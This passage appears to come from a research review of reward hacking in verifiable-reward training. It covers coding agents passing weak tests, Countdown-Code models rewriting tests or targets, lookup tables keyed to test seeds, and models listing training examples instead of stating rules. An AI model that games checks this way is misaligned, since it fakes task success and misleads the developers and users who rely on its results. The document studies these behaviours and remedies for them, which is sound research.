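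These figures measure what the tests allow when code is written to fool them. Training depends on what a model writes to earn the reward, so Rajan also examined real training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B was fine-tuned on 5,016 transcripts, kept because their patches passed the tests, much as in expert iteration. Rajan had language models compare 873 of these patches with the correct fixes, and they judged 6.9% to be wrong. Language models also judged 5.4% of patches to be wrong in data from R2E-Gym and 2.3% in a newer set from NVIDIA. A second model's review of the first set would have raised its figure to about 10%.

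Some of the wrong patches exploited the tests, unlike the honest mistakes Zhang found. One detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. Such a patch can pass without access to the test files, so protecting those files from tampering wouldn't stop it.

Repairing a benchmark by hand is slow and doesn't catch everything. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes cutting a benchmark from 731 tasks to 642 and repairing many of those that remained. The defects included insufficient tests. Rajan puts the work at 404 engineer-hours. In a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, Rajan still found 23 whose tests accepted a wrong patch. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a 16-entry table of the queries in the tests.

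### What maintainers think of passing patches

A software project may not want a patch even if it passes the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and these four didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

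Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, and the adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores on average. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

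Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but they rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. It therefore doesn't follow that half of the patches are false positives. The models also had no chance to respond to feedback, as human contributors normally can. In an earlier study, METR had its own staff review one model's work on 18 much larger tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable.

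The study also does not show that training caused the difference, because METR tested finished models rather than the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Approval rates rose an estimated 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which might suggest a growing verifier gap. But that estimate had a standard error of 5.5 points, and it fell to 4.1 (standard error 12.1) when METR included only the leading model at each date.

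### Training agents on better tests

A different group, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), ran the closest counterpart to the MBPP experiment for real software. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, they trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on tasks from SWE-Gym, a set of GitHub issues. They counted a passing patch as a false positive only if two language models judged it wrong and a program then demonstrated the fault. Even so, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were false positives, and another 37.3% were unclear.

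Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on the same 512 tasks with and without extra tests. The extra tests covered 143 of the tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. On those 143 tasks, they lowered the training reward by about 13 points. Stricter tests reject more patches from any model, so this drop alone doesn't show that the model behaved differently. When the researchers applied the new tests to patches from the model that had never trained on them, its reward fell by nearly as much. Training on the stricter tests raised the pass rate under those tests by only 0.4 points in one comparison and 1.8 in another.

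As in the MBPP experiment, false positives didn't become more common during training. The new tests rejected about 19% of the original model's passing patches throughout. Scores on new tasks barely changed, falling by 0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and rising by 1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, both well within the variation between runs. But those benchmarks also use imperfect tests, so scores might not improve even if the model wrote fewer wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues also cite Arctic-SWE, a project that found a gain from strengthening the tests on many more tasks, though only in single runs.

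Correcting false negatives had a clearer effect. Zhang and colleagues examined the tests for 2,001 tasks and found that 55% of the tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. According to OpenAI, this is common because programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not every valid solution. Zhang and colleagues removed or repaired such tasks and trained on a set equal in size to the original and similar in difficulty. Scores were 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than after training on the original tasks.

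One of the faulty tasks shows that a model can learn the verifier from false negatives too. The task was to add a warning about an outdated feature. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the test required the exact sentence from the original fix. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that passed reproduced that sentence, and four others failed only because their wording differed. GRPO therefore rewarded the model for matching a sentence it could only have guessed or remembered.

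### From one coding benchmark to another

Another way to tell the two kinds of learning apart is to keep the programming language and change the source of the problems. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B on competition problems, with only the public tests as the verifier. Before training, 20.7% of the programs that passed these tests on the CodeContests benchmark were wrong, as were 64.5% on the TACO benchmark.

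A program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, whereas one that passes may or may not be right. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a method, NOPO, that learns only from rejected attempts. For a rejected program $y$, let

$$\Delta=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x),$$

which measures how much more likely the program has become than under the starting model. The method minimises

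$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta\Delta}\big),$$

where $c$ is the number of accepted attempts in a group of $G$ and $\beta$ controls how quickly the penalty fades. Training pushes the rejected program's probability down, but the push weakens as the program becomes rarer than it was at the start. If four of 16 attempts pass, each rejected attempt counts at a quarter of full weight. If none pass, the group has no effect, because the model has found nothing better to move towards. Accepted programs affect the weight but never receive a direct reward.

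Xu and colleagues then tested the trained models on benchmarks they hadn't trained on. These are the pass@16 scores:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | TACO | 13.6 | 12.7 | 15.8 |
| CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | 34.4 | 32.6 | 40.6 |
| CodeContests | CodeForces | 22.9 | 24.6 | 32.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | TACO | 13.6 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | 41.2 | 39.8 | 49.4 |
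| LiveCodeBench | CodeForces | 22.9 | 22.5 | 30.4 |

GRPO raised pass@16 on CodeContests from 41.2 to 43.8, but five of its six scores on other benchmarks fell slightly. NOPO improved all six of those scores. Xu and colleagues interpret the GRPO result as overfitting to CodeContests, the source benchmark.

Their other results suggest a different explanation. On CodeContests, GRPO raised the success rate for a single attempt from 25.0% to 37.2%, while NOPO raised it only to 26.9%. But with 512 attempts, the GRPO model solved 48.5% of the problems, fewer than the starting model (51.1%) or the NOPO model (67.0%). GRPO had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but had reduced the variety of its attempts. The transfer scores are all for 16 attempts, where variety helps, so they don't show whether the gain on a single attempt carried over.

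It is also unclear whether false positives contributed much to the failure to transfer. An older method that emphasises rejected attempts but still gives accepted ones a small reward did almost as well as NOPO. After training on CodeContests, it averaged 27.7 on the other benchmarks, compared with 29.5 for NOPO and 23.3 for GRPO. Repeating the GRPO run with complete tests instead of the public ones would help settle the question. If its gains still didn't transfer, the weak tests couldn't be the main cause.

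## Accepted solutions that contain cheating: the Countdown-Code experiments

The wrong programs that passed Zhang's weak tests looked like genuine attempts, but a model can also get work accepted by tampering with the check, as LongCat-Flash-Prover did with the text around its theorems. A new model could pick up this habit from an older one, because developers often fine-tune new models on an older model's accepted transcripts before reinforcement learning, and a few of those transcripts may contain cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such transcripts, using a puzzle simple enough for a program to tell every real solution from a fake one.

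### A puzzle with an editable test

In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. If the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57, one solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10 = 83 − 16 − 10 = 57.

Countdown-Code turns the Countdown puzzle into a programming task with two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains the test. The model returns edited versions of both files and earns the reward if the returned test accepts the returned solution. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or changing the test. The reference verifier checks the expression against the original numbers and target.

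Khalifa and colleagues print two attempts at the puzzle above. Qwen2.5-3B tried three expressions, which came to 29, 163 and 175, and then changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B tried a few combinations and replaced the test with one that accepts anything. Both attempts earned the reward. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as cheating if it passes the returned test but fails the reference check, so the cheating rate is essentially the verifier gap.

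The word "cheating" is a little harsh, given the prompt. The prompt instructs the model to reach the target by arithmetic, but it also states that the reward depends on the test passing, and it never forbids changing the test.

### Cheating learned from accepted traces

To make the fine-tuning data, Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed. This is the usual filter, but in about 1.2% of the accepted traces, or roughly 190, o4-mini had cheated by tampering with the files. It hadn't been asked to do this, but occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution.

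Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO, without fine-tuning them on these traces, and two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on the traces and repeated the reinforcement learning.

| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning on accepted traces first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Learned to cheat | Not in this comparison |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Learned to cheat | Not in this comparison |
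| Qwen2.5-7B | Did not | Peaked at 80–90% cheating |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not | Peaked at 80–90% cheating |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Did not | Under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Did not | Under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Did not | No sustained cheating |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not | Near zero |

Two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat by reinforcement learning alone, and their true scores stopped rising when they did. The other six didn't cheat without the fine-tuning. With it, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true scores fell as the cheating spread. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most likely next token, and on 85.0% with random sampling.

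The traces also influenced how the models cheated. In its examples, o4-mini usually cheated by weakening the test, and Qwen2.5-7B did the same in almost every case. Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, changed the target every time.

A rough calculation shows how so few examples could matter. Suppose a fine-tuned model cheats on 1.2% of its attempts, like its teacher. With eight attempts per puzzle, about 9% of groups would contain at least one cheat, or about three of the 32 groups in each step. If the model cheated on only one attempt in 10,000, a group with a cheat would appear about once in 40 steps. Since o4-mini cheated when it was stuck, its students probably also cheated on hard puzzles, where a lone accepted attempt gets the largest possible advantage.

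The share of cheating traces seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 traces each, of which 5, 10 or 20% cheated. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating on about 80% of attempts at all three levels. The 5% set contained only 100 cheating traces. The original data contained 190 or so, yet the same model cheated on under 20% of attempts after training on it. However, the original data also gave the model far more practice at solving puzzles honestly, which may have helped limit the cheating.

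Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60% of attempts after reinforcement learning alone, but its cheating rate levelled off at about 19% when it was fine-tuned on the 5% set before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on mostly honest solutions probably made it better at the puzzles, so there were fewer that it could pass only by cheating.

Gupta and Joshi list a similar experiment in which the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite its evaluator. Its early attempts to cheat failed and became less common, but cheating later returned and reached 99.9%, while the model's true success rate fell to 1.2%.

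### Transfer to other coding tasks

Khalifa and colleagues next gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and a LeetCode collection. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and kept the rest hidden. GPT-5-nano then checked each solution that passed the visible tests for cheating, such as copying the expected outputs into the code. Its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

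On HumanEval, the share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 4% in the original model to 41% in the fully trained one for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% after reinforcement learning. On the harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were between 10% and 14%.

The models now cheated by fitting their code to the test's expected answers instead of weakening the test. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward rather than a single trick. That is probably part of the explanation, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The HumanEval prompt closely follows the Countdown prompt, with the same two files and the same statement that only a passing test earns the reward, so the models may have repeated a habit in a familiar situation. The cheating rate is also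 a share of only the solutions that pass the visible tests, so it would rise if training made a model worse at honest programming, even if the model cheated no more often.

### Removing the cheating traces

The simplest remedy worked best. Khalifa and colleagues used the reference verifier to remove every cheating trace from the fine-tuning data, then repeated the same training with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the true score reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. This is the most convincing evidence that the 1.2% of traces that contained cheating caused the collapse, since fine-tuning on the remaining o4-mini traces didn't produce it. They ran this comparison on only one model.

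Filtering requires checking a fixed set of traces for true correctness, but only once. Where that isn't possible, a developer can penalise tampering during reinforcement learning. In Countdown-Code, a program can detect tampering by comparing the returned files with the originals. For each cheat, Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1, and larger penalties worked better.

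The GRPO formula suggests why. Take a group of one honest solution, six cheats and one failure, ignoring the small reward for correct formatting:

| Penalty | Advantage of the honest solution | Advantage of each cheat | Advantage of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0.25 | +1.15 | +0.23 | −2.52 |
| 0.75 | +2.52 | −0.23 | −1.15 |

With a small penalty, a cheating solution still scores above its group's average, so training reinforces it. Even with the large penalty, cheating solutions score higher than failed ones, so they keep a positive advantage on puzzles that no honest attempt solves. The penalties still let the true score recover, and the largest penalty cut Qwen2.5-7B's cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

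Instructions that forbade changing the test worked less well. They suppressed cheating, but the true score settled near 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a strict one.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026), from another group, uses the same puzzle to test a remedy that tolerates some bad examples. It adds a second reward, from a model that learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from demonstrations. Although 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, the trained model rarely cheated, and it solved nearly as many puzzles as a model rewarded for true correctness. A model trained with ordinary RLVR quickly learned to cheat. The method depends on most demonstrations being free of cheating.

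### Honest answers that still taught cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) constructed a case in which removing every cheating transcript was not enough, although the Countdown result might suggest that it would be.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems and their tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong test's input as a special case. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and 28% of its programs special-cased. They then sampled ten answers per problem, kept an honest one where they could, and checked the results with a language-model judge and by hand. This left 146 examples without special-casing.

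Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples and tested it on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction to special-case in the training prompts, the model cheated less than before fine-tuning. When they removed the instruction, the model cheated significantly more than before fine-tuning, even though every training example was honest.

Azarbal and colleagues' explanation is that the examples taught the model to think about the tests. They found that the model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special case, then wrote the ordinary, correct function. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the whole transcript,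 including the part where it considers cheating. The same could happen in reinforcement learning, since GRPO gives every token in an accepted transcript the same advantage.

Imitating honest answers could increase cheating if it makes a model's reasoning turn to passing the tests more often. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model's reasoning does this on 5% of problems and the model cheats on half of those, or 2.5% of all problems. If fine-tuning raises the 5% to 32%, as in the training data, and the model then cheats on only 20% of those problems, it cheats on 6.4% of all problems. A model that started at 80% for both rates would cheat on 64% of problems before training, so the same examples would make it cheat less.

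Other models fit this pattern. Azarbal and colleagues trained three of them on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers with the instruction removed. After training, GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high cheating rates to begin with, cheated less. For every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

### Other explanations for the effect

The instruction may have influenced the outputs in ways that a reader can't see. Models can pick up traits from another model's outputs even when the text seems unrelated to the trait, mainly when both models started from the same base model. This may explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the examples, but it can't easily explain the effect in the other models.

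*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) gives related evidence that an unsafe tendency can pass from teacher models to a student despite filtering. The filter removed 39% to 84% of the teachers' outputs, and the remaining actions looked more cautious than an ordinary model's. Simple word counts perfectly distinguished the teachers' outputs from the ordinary model's, because the teachers wrote much shorter plans.

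Filtering can also change which problems remain. A commenter on Azarbal and colleagues' post suggested that the filter might keep mostly problems where special-casing is awkward and the closest the model comes to cheating is talking about the tests. Sampling ten answers per problem limits this effect. Even if the model cheated 90% of the time on a problem, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of the ten answers was honest.

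A few missed cheats probably did not cause the effect. Azarbal found two or three that the judge had overlooked and removed them, and the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Programs with "perfect labels" can still be wrong. One of the ten random examples in the post is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 0 for the list 1, 0, which needs one swap.

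The most useful missing experiment would be to train on the same programs without the reasoning. If the increase disappeared, the reasoning would be the likely cause. Azarbal and colleagues agree it would be valuable. They tested only one kind of task, and they think their mechanism is almost certainly not why the leading models cheat today.

The change of prompt probably explains why filtering worked in Countdown-Code but failed here. o4-mini wrote its traces under the same prompt that its students later saw, and it rarely cheated, so few of the traces left after filtering would have had much to do with cheating. GPT-4o-mini wrote its answers under an instruction to cheat if necessary, and training on them taught it to reason that way without the instruction. A developer who filters transcripts should therefore also know what prompt produced them.

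Inoculation prompting can reduce cheating. The developer tells the model during training that it may exploit the loophole, then removes this permission afterwards. Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on nearly every attempt with the permission and almost never without it. The models had apparently learned to cheat when told they could. But the method kept Qwen2.5-7B's true score lower early in training, and the score only partly recovered.

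### How far the habit spreads

A model that learns one way to cheat may learn others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own weak verifier. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models also used unseen ones more often. Qwen models did so only when the prompt asked them to cheat. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a study in which training on harmless examples of cheating led to new kinds of cheating and sometimes to broader misbehaviour.

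MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. Other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment exactly without Anthropic's models and environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried a close equivalent with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on programming problems with three planted loopholes. The models learned about the loopholes from a prompt that forbade using them, from about 70,000 synthetic documents, or from both.

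| Source of knowledge about the loopholes | Models that learned to cheat | Overall misbehaviour in listed runs | Highest rate on one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | All four, at most settings | 4.0–6.4% | 27% |
| Documents | Both Olmo models | 5.7–12.8% | 65% |
| Both | All four | 2.3–14.8% | 71% |

Cheating was much easier to produce than wider misbehaviour. The overall score averages six tests, and the highest rates all come from one called Frame Colleague. In the run that scored 14.8% overall, that test accounts for about four-fifths of the score. For the prompt setting, Golechha and colleagues list the runs with the worst misbehaviour, so the table is not a random sample.

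The documents alone raised the misbehaviour scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, so some of the misbehaviour didn't come from rewarded cheating. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its control, but the difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, whose control had also got slightly worse. With both the prompt and the documents, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour score fell.

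Training models to have better values or to see cheating as less bad has had limited success. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that training GPT-OSS 20B to have a good character didn't stop it from learning to cheat on coding tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training models on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. This was meant to keep cheating from spreading to other misbehaviour, but it spread anyway.

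Golechha and colleagues also trained models with a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. These models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. They also misbehaved less on the other tests than models that reasoned openly about the exploit. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the models trained with the penalty may have memorised the exploit rather than reasoned their way to it. A filter for suspicious reasoning would miss many of these transcripts.

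## Rule induction: listing the examples instead of finding the rule

The Countdown-Code models could pass by rewriting the test, but a model can also exploit a check it cannot edit. In rule induction, the model sees a few labelled examples and must state a general rule that explains the labels. A program then checks whether the rule reproduces the labels, but an answer that merely repeats them also passes.

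### Two ways to check a rule about trains

In *SLR*, Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) built SLR-Bench, a benchmark of about 19,000 such problems based on an old machine-learning puzzle about trains. Each train has one or more cars with properties such as colour, length and type of wall. A generator picks a hidden rule, makes up trains at random, and labels them eastbound or westbound according to the rule. The model sees the trains and their labels and must write a rule in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The benchmark has 20 levels, ranging from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five.

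Suppose train0 is eastbound and its only car, c0, is red. Train1 is westbound and its only car, c1, is blue. The obvious rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. But the statement "train0 is eastbound" also labels both trains correctly, because Prolog treats anything it can't derive as false, so train1 counts as not eastbound.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, by Helff and a partly different group, adds a second check called isomorphic perturbation testing. It takes the same answer, gives every train and car a new name, and checks the labels again. Here train0 becomes t7, train1 becomes t4, and their cars become k7 and k4:

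| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| train0 is eastbound | Passes | Fails, because it doesn't make t7 eastbound |
| A train is eastbound if it contains the car c0 | Passes | Fails, because no train contains c0 |

To state this exactly, let $B$ be the facts about the trains, $E^+$ the statements that should follow (that train0 is eastbound) and $E^-$ those that should not (that train1 is eastbound). The label check accepts an answer $H$, written $V(H;B,E^+,E^-)=1$, if $B$ and $H$ together imply everything in $E^+$ and nothing in $E^-$. Let $\varphi$ be the renaming. Then $H$ is a shortcut if

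$$V(H;B,E^+,E^-)=1\quad\text{and}\quad V\big(H;\varphi(B),\varphi(E^+),\varphi(E^-)\big)=0.$$

Renaming changes only the facts and labels, and $H$ stays as the model wrote it. An ordinary rule that mentions no train or car by name can't be a shortcut in this sense, because renaming doesn't change anything the rule refers to.

The renaming tests for Lean provers had the models attempt each renamed problem again. *ALBI* (2026) does the same with a system that searches for logical rules with a language model's help, renaming the properties and testing whether the system still finds a rule. Isomorphic perturbation testing involves no second attempt, so luck can't explain a changed verdict. If the label check is treated as the training verifier and the renaming check as the reference, the share of tasks with a shortcut is, for practical purposes, the verifier gap.

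### Which models list the examples

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* tested 14 models on 1,000 problems, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. Each model wrote one answer per problem, and one model did so at each of three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Shortcuts, basic and easy (500 tasks) | Shortcuts, medium (250) | Shortcuts, hard (250) | Valid rules, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
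| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–2% |
| Four GPT-4 models, GPT-5 chat, three Ministral 3 models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

GPT-5 nano found a valid rule on only 3% of the hard problems, but the label check would have passed it on about 77%.

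The paper's conclusion that models trained with RLVR "systematically abandon rule induction", with GPT-5 and Olmo 3 as examples, is too broad. Of the 500 shortcuts in the table, 368 came from GPT-5 nano and 115 from GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 itself took a shortcut on four problems in 1,000, and the two Olmo 3 models never did. Olmo 3.1, which had the same training as Olmo 3 32B but with more RLVR, took 13. The paper interprets this as a sign that further optimisation uncovers and reinforces the shortcut. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but Olmo 3.1 also did worse on the basic problems (81% against 99%), so it differs from its predecessor in more than its use of shortcuts.

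AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, a later and larger survey from the group behind the paper, makes the pattern look even less like a general effect of RLVR. It covers 56 combinations of model and effort level. OpenAI's models account for 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts, including 140 from o3-mini. The Gemini, GLM, Kimi, Qwen and Nemotron models took between zero and three each, though many of them are reasoning models, which developers usually train with some form of RLVR. The behavior doesn't seem permanent at OpenAI, since GPT-5.4 mini took no shortcuts.

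EleutherAI's coding experiments suggest the same thing, since GPT-OSS models took up new exploits more readily than Qwen models. EleutherAI had also found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and suspects this was because it used Qwen 3. Something in how OpenAI trained these models may therefore matter more than RLVR itself. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed that training, and the paper describes its labels for which OpenAI models had RLVR as presumptions.

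The comparison group has problems too. The paper counts Ministral among the models without RLVR. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the developers trained the reasoning versions, but not the instruction-following ones, with GRPO on mathematics and code. The label is therefore right only if the survey used the instruction-following versions. The GPT-4 models also reason far less before answering. GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens per problem, while GPT-5 mini wrote 13,100 at high effort. At low effort, GPT-5 mini wrote 1,200 and took no shortcuts. Longer reasoning could explain some of the apparent effect of RLVR.

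No independent group appears to have replicated the survey or published a reply to it since the paper came out in April 2026.

### Harder problems and more effort

Of the 500 shortcuts, 459 were on the ten harder levels and 41 were on the ten easier ones. Finding the rule gets much harder as the trains, properties and conditions multiply, but listing the examples hardly gets harder, because even at the top level the model only has to copy 16 labels from the prompt.

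That explains why a model might fall back on a list when it can't find a rule. It doesn't explain why most models that can't find a rule still don't write one. GPT-4o solved about 1% of the hard problems and listed on none. The results for GPT-5 mini on the hard tier are more informative, since they come from one model:

| Effort | Problems without a valid rule (of 250) | Shortcuts | Share of these problems |
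|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About 230 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | About 192 | 18 | 9% |
| High | About 140 | 59 | 42% |

With more effort the model failed less often, but when it did fail, it was far more likely to have listed the examples. The paper suggests that extra computation widens the search over strategies, including those that exploit the verifier. A more specific guess is that at low effort the model submits the first plausible rule without testing it on every train. At high effort it would test the rule, see that it's wrong, and keep looking until something fits. The researchers had only black-box access to the GPT-5 models, so they couldn't check the models' reasoning for this.

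Across all 1,000 problems, GPT-5 mini's shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 83 with effort, and the paper presents more effort as a cause of more shortcuts. AIML-TUDA's later results for other models don't rise steadily:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 5 | 4 |

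For GPT-OSS 120B, the share of problems solved with a valid rule rose from 55% at medium effort to 67.5% at high effort, so the extra reasoning may have led it to replace some lists with rules. GPT-5 nano's small decline in shortcuts may instead be due to invalid code, because the share of its answers that were valid Prolog fell from 99% to 85%, and answers that don't run can't count as shortcuts.

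The paper also argues that small models list examples more often because they have a weaker grasp of the task. The leaderboard gives little support for this claim. Qwen-3.5 4B took two shortcuts and Olmo 3 7B took none, even though both are weaker at the task than GPT-5 nano.

### Training against each check

The researchers also ran an experiment, because a survey of finished models can't show that the label check causes listing. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages of training for the open Olmo 3 reasoning models: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and RLVR. The researchers took the 7B model from just before RLVR and trained two copies on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. They used the label check to reward one copy and the renaming check to reward the other, and kept everything else the same.

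In the first run, the scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then the label score kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off. By the end the gap was about 3.5 out of a maximum reward of 10, or roughly 35 percentage points if every accepted answer earned the full reward. In the second run the gap stayed near zero.

This is much stronger evidence than the survey, because the gap was negligible at the start, grew during training, and appeared only when lists earned a reward. False positives didn't spread like this in Zhang's experiments with weak unit tests, probably because each of those bugs fitted only one problem, whereas a list passes the label check on every SLR-Bench problem. The 250-step delay would fit a behaviour that was rare at first.

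However, there was only one run per reward, so the timing and size of the gap are only rough estimates. The renaming score levelled off but didn't collapse. The model apparently stopped getting better at finding new rules but could still find the ones it had found before, unlike the cheating models in Countdown-Code, which seemed to lose abilities they already had.

The second run doesn't prove that training against the renaming check produces general rules, because the researchers scored that copy with the same check it had trained on. Renaming changes the trains' and cars' names but keeps colours, shapes and other properties. A model could therefore pass both checks by describing each eastbound train in enough detail to single it out and joining the descriptions with "or", which would still be listing the examples.

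Scoring the answers on new trains labelled by the hidden rule would catch such lists, and the generator can produce as many trains as needed. But this test would be unfair on problems with very few examples. If the only eastbound train has a car that is both red and long, and the only westbound train's car is neither, "has a long car" is as good an answer as "has a red car". Helff and colleagues deliberately accept any rule that separates the given trains, even if it differs from the hidden one.

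They also built SLR-Homes, a set of 500 similar problems about houses, which could show whether a model's skill carries over to another subject. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the correct rules for the train problems, without a verifier, its score on SLR-Homes rose from 10.3% to 42.3%. Some of that gain probably came from learning to write valid Prolog. The same training raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 38.0% to 40.7%. Running the two Olmo copies on SLR-Homes would show whether the copy that learned to list trains also lists houses, and whether the other learned anything about finding rules that applies beyond trains.

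### Whether the instructions rule out a list

Listing is an exploit only if the task forbids it, and the SLR-Bench prompt could be clearer about this. It requires a Prolog rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body", where "Train" stands for any train and "Body" for the conditions. The rule must use only the listed properties, must separate the trains perfectly, and should have as few conditions as possible. A bare list of eastbound trains breaks the instructions because it doesn't have the required form. But the prompt doesn't explicitly forbid a rule that mentions particular trains or cars.

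The third answer in the two-train example, "A train is eastbound if it contains the car c0", exploits this gap. It has the right form, uses only a listed property, and has one condition where the intended rule needs two (that the train has a car, and that the car is red). On the smallest problems, a model that followed the wording literally could prefer it. With 16 eastbound trains, the same approach would need a long chain of alternatives, so the request for a short rule would count against it.

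A model may also name objects without exploiting anything. Helff and colleagues' error analysis found that small models such as Llama-3.2-1B copied names from the prompt because they couldn't turn examples into a general statement. About 1% of answers in that study named a particular object where the variable "Train" belonged, and none of those answers passed. GPT-5 nano's lists differ because they get every label right on problems with dozens of trains. Still, GPT-5 nano earned no reward for them in the survey and had no information about how its answers would be checked. The lists may have been an attempt to pass a test, or the prompt's requirement of perfect separation may have led the model to choose a correct list over a wrong rule.

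A simple test would be to rerun GPT-5 nano with a sentence added to the prompt that forbids naming individual trains or cars. If the lists disappeared, the unclear instructions would be largely to blame. If they continued, a misunderstanding would be a much less plausible explanation.

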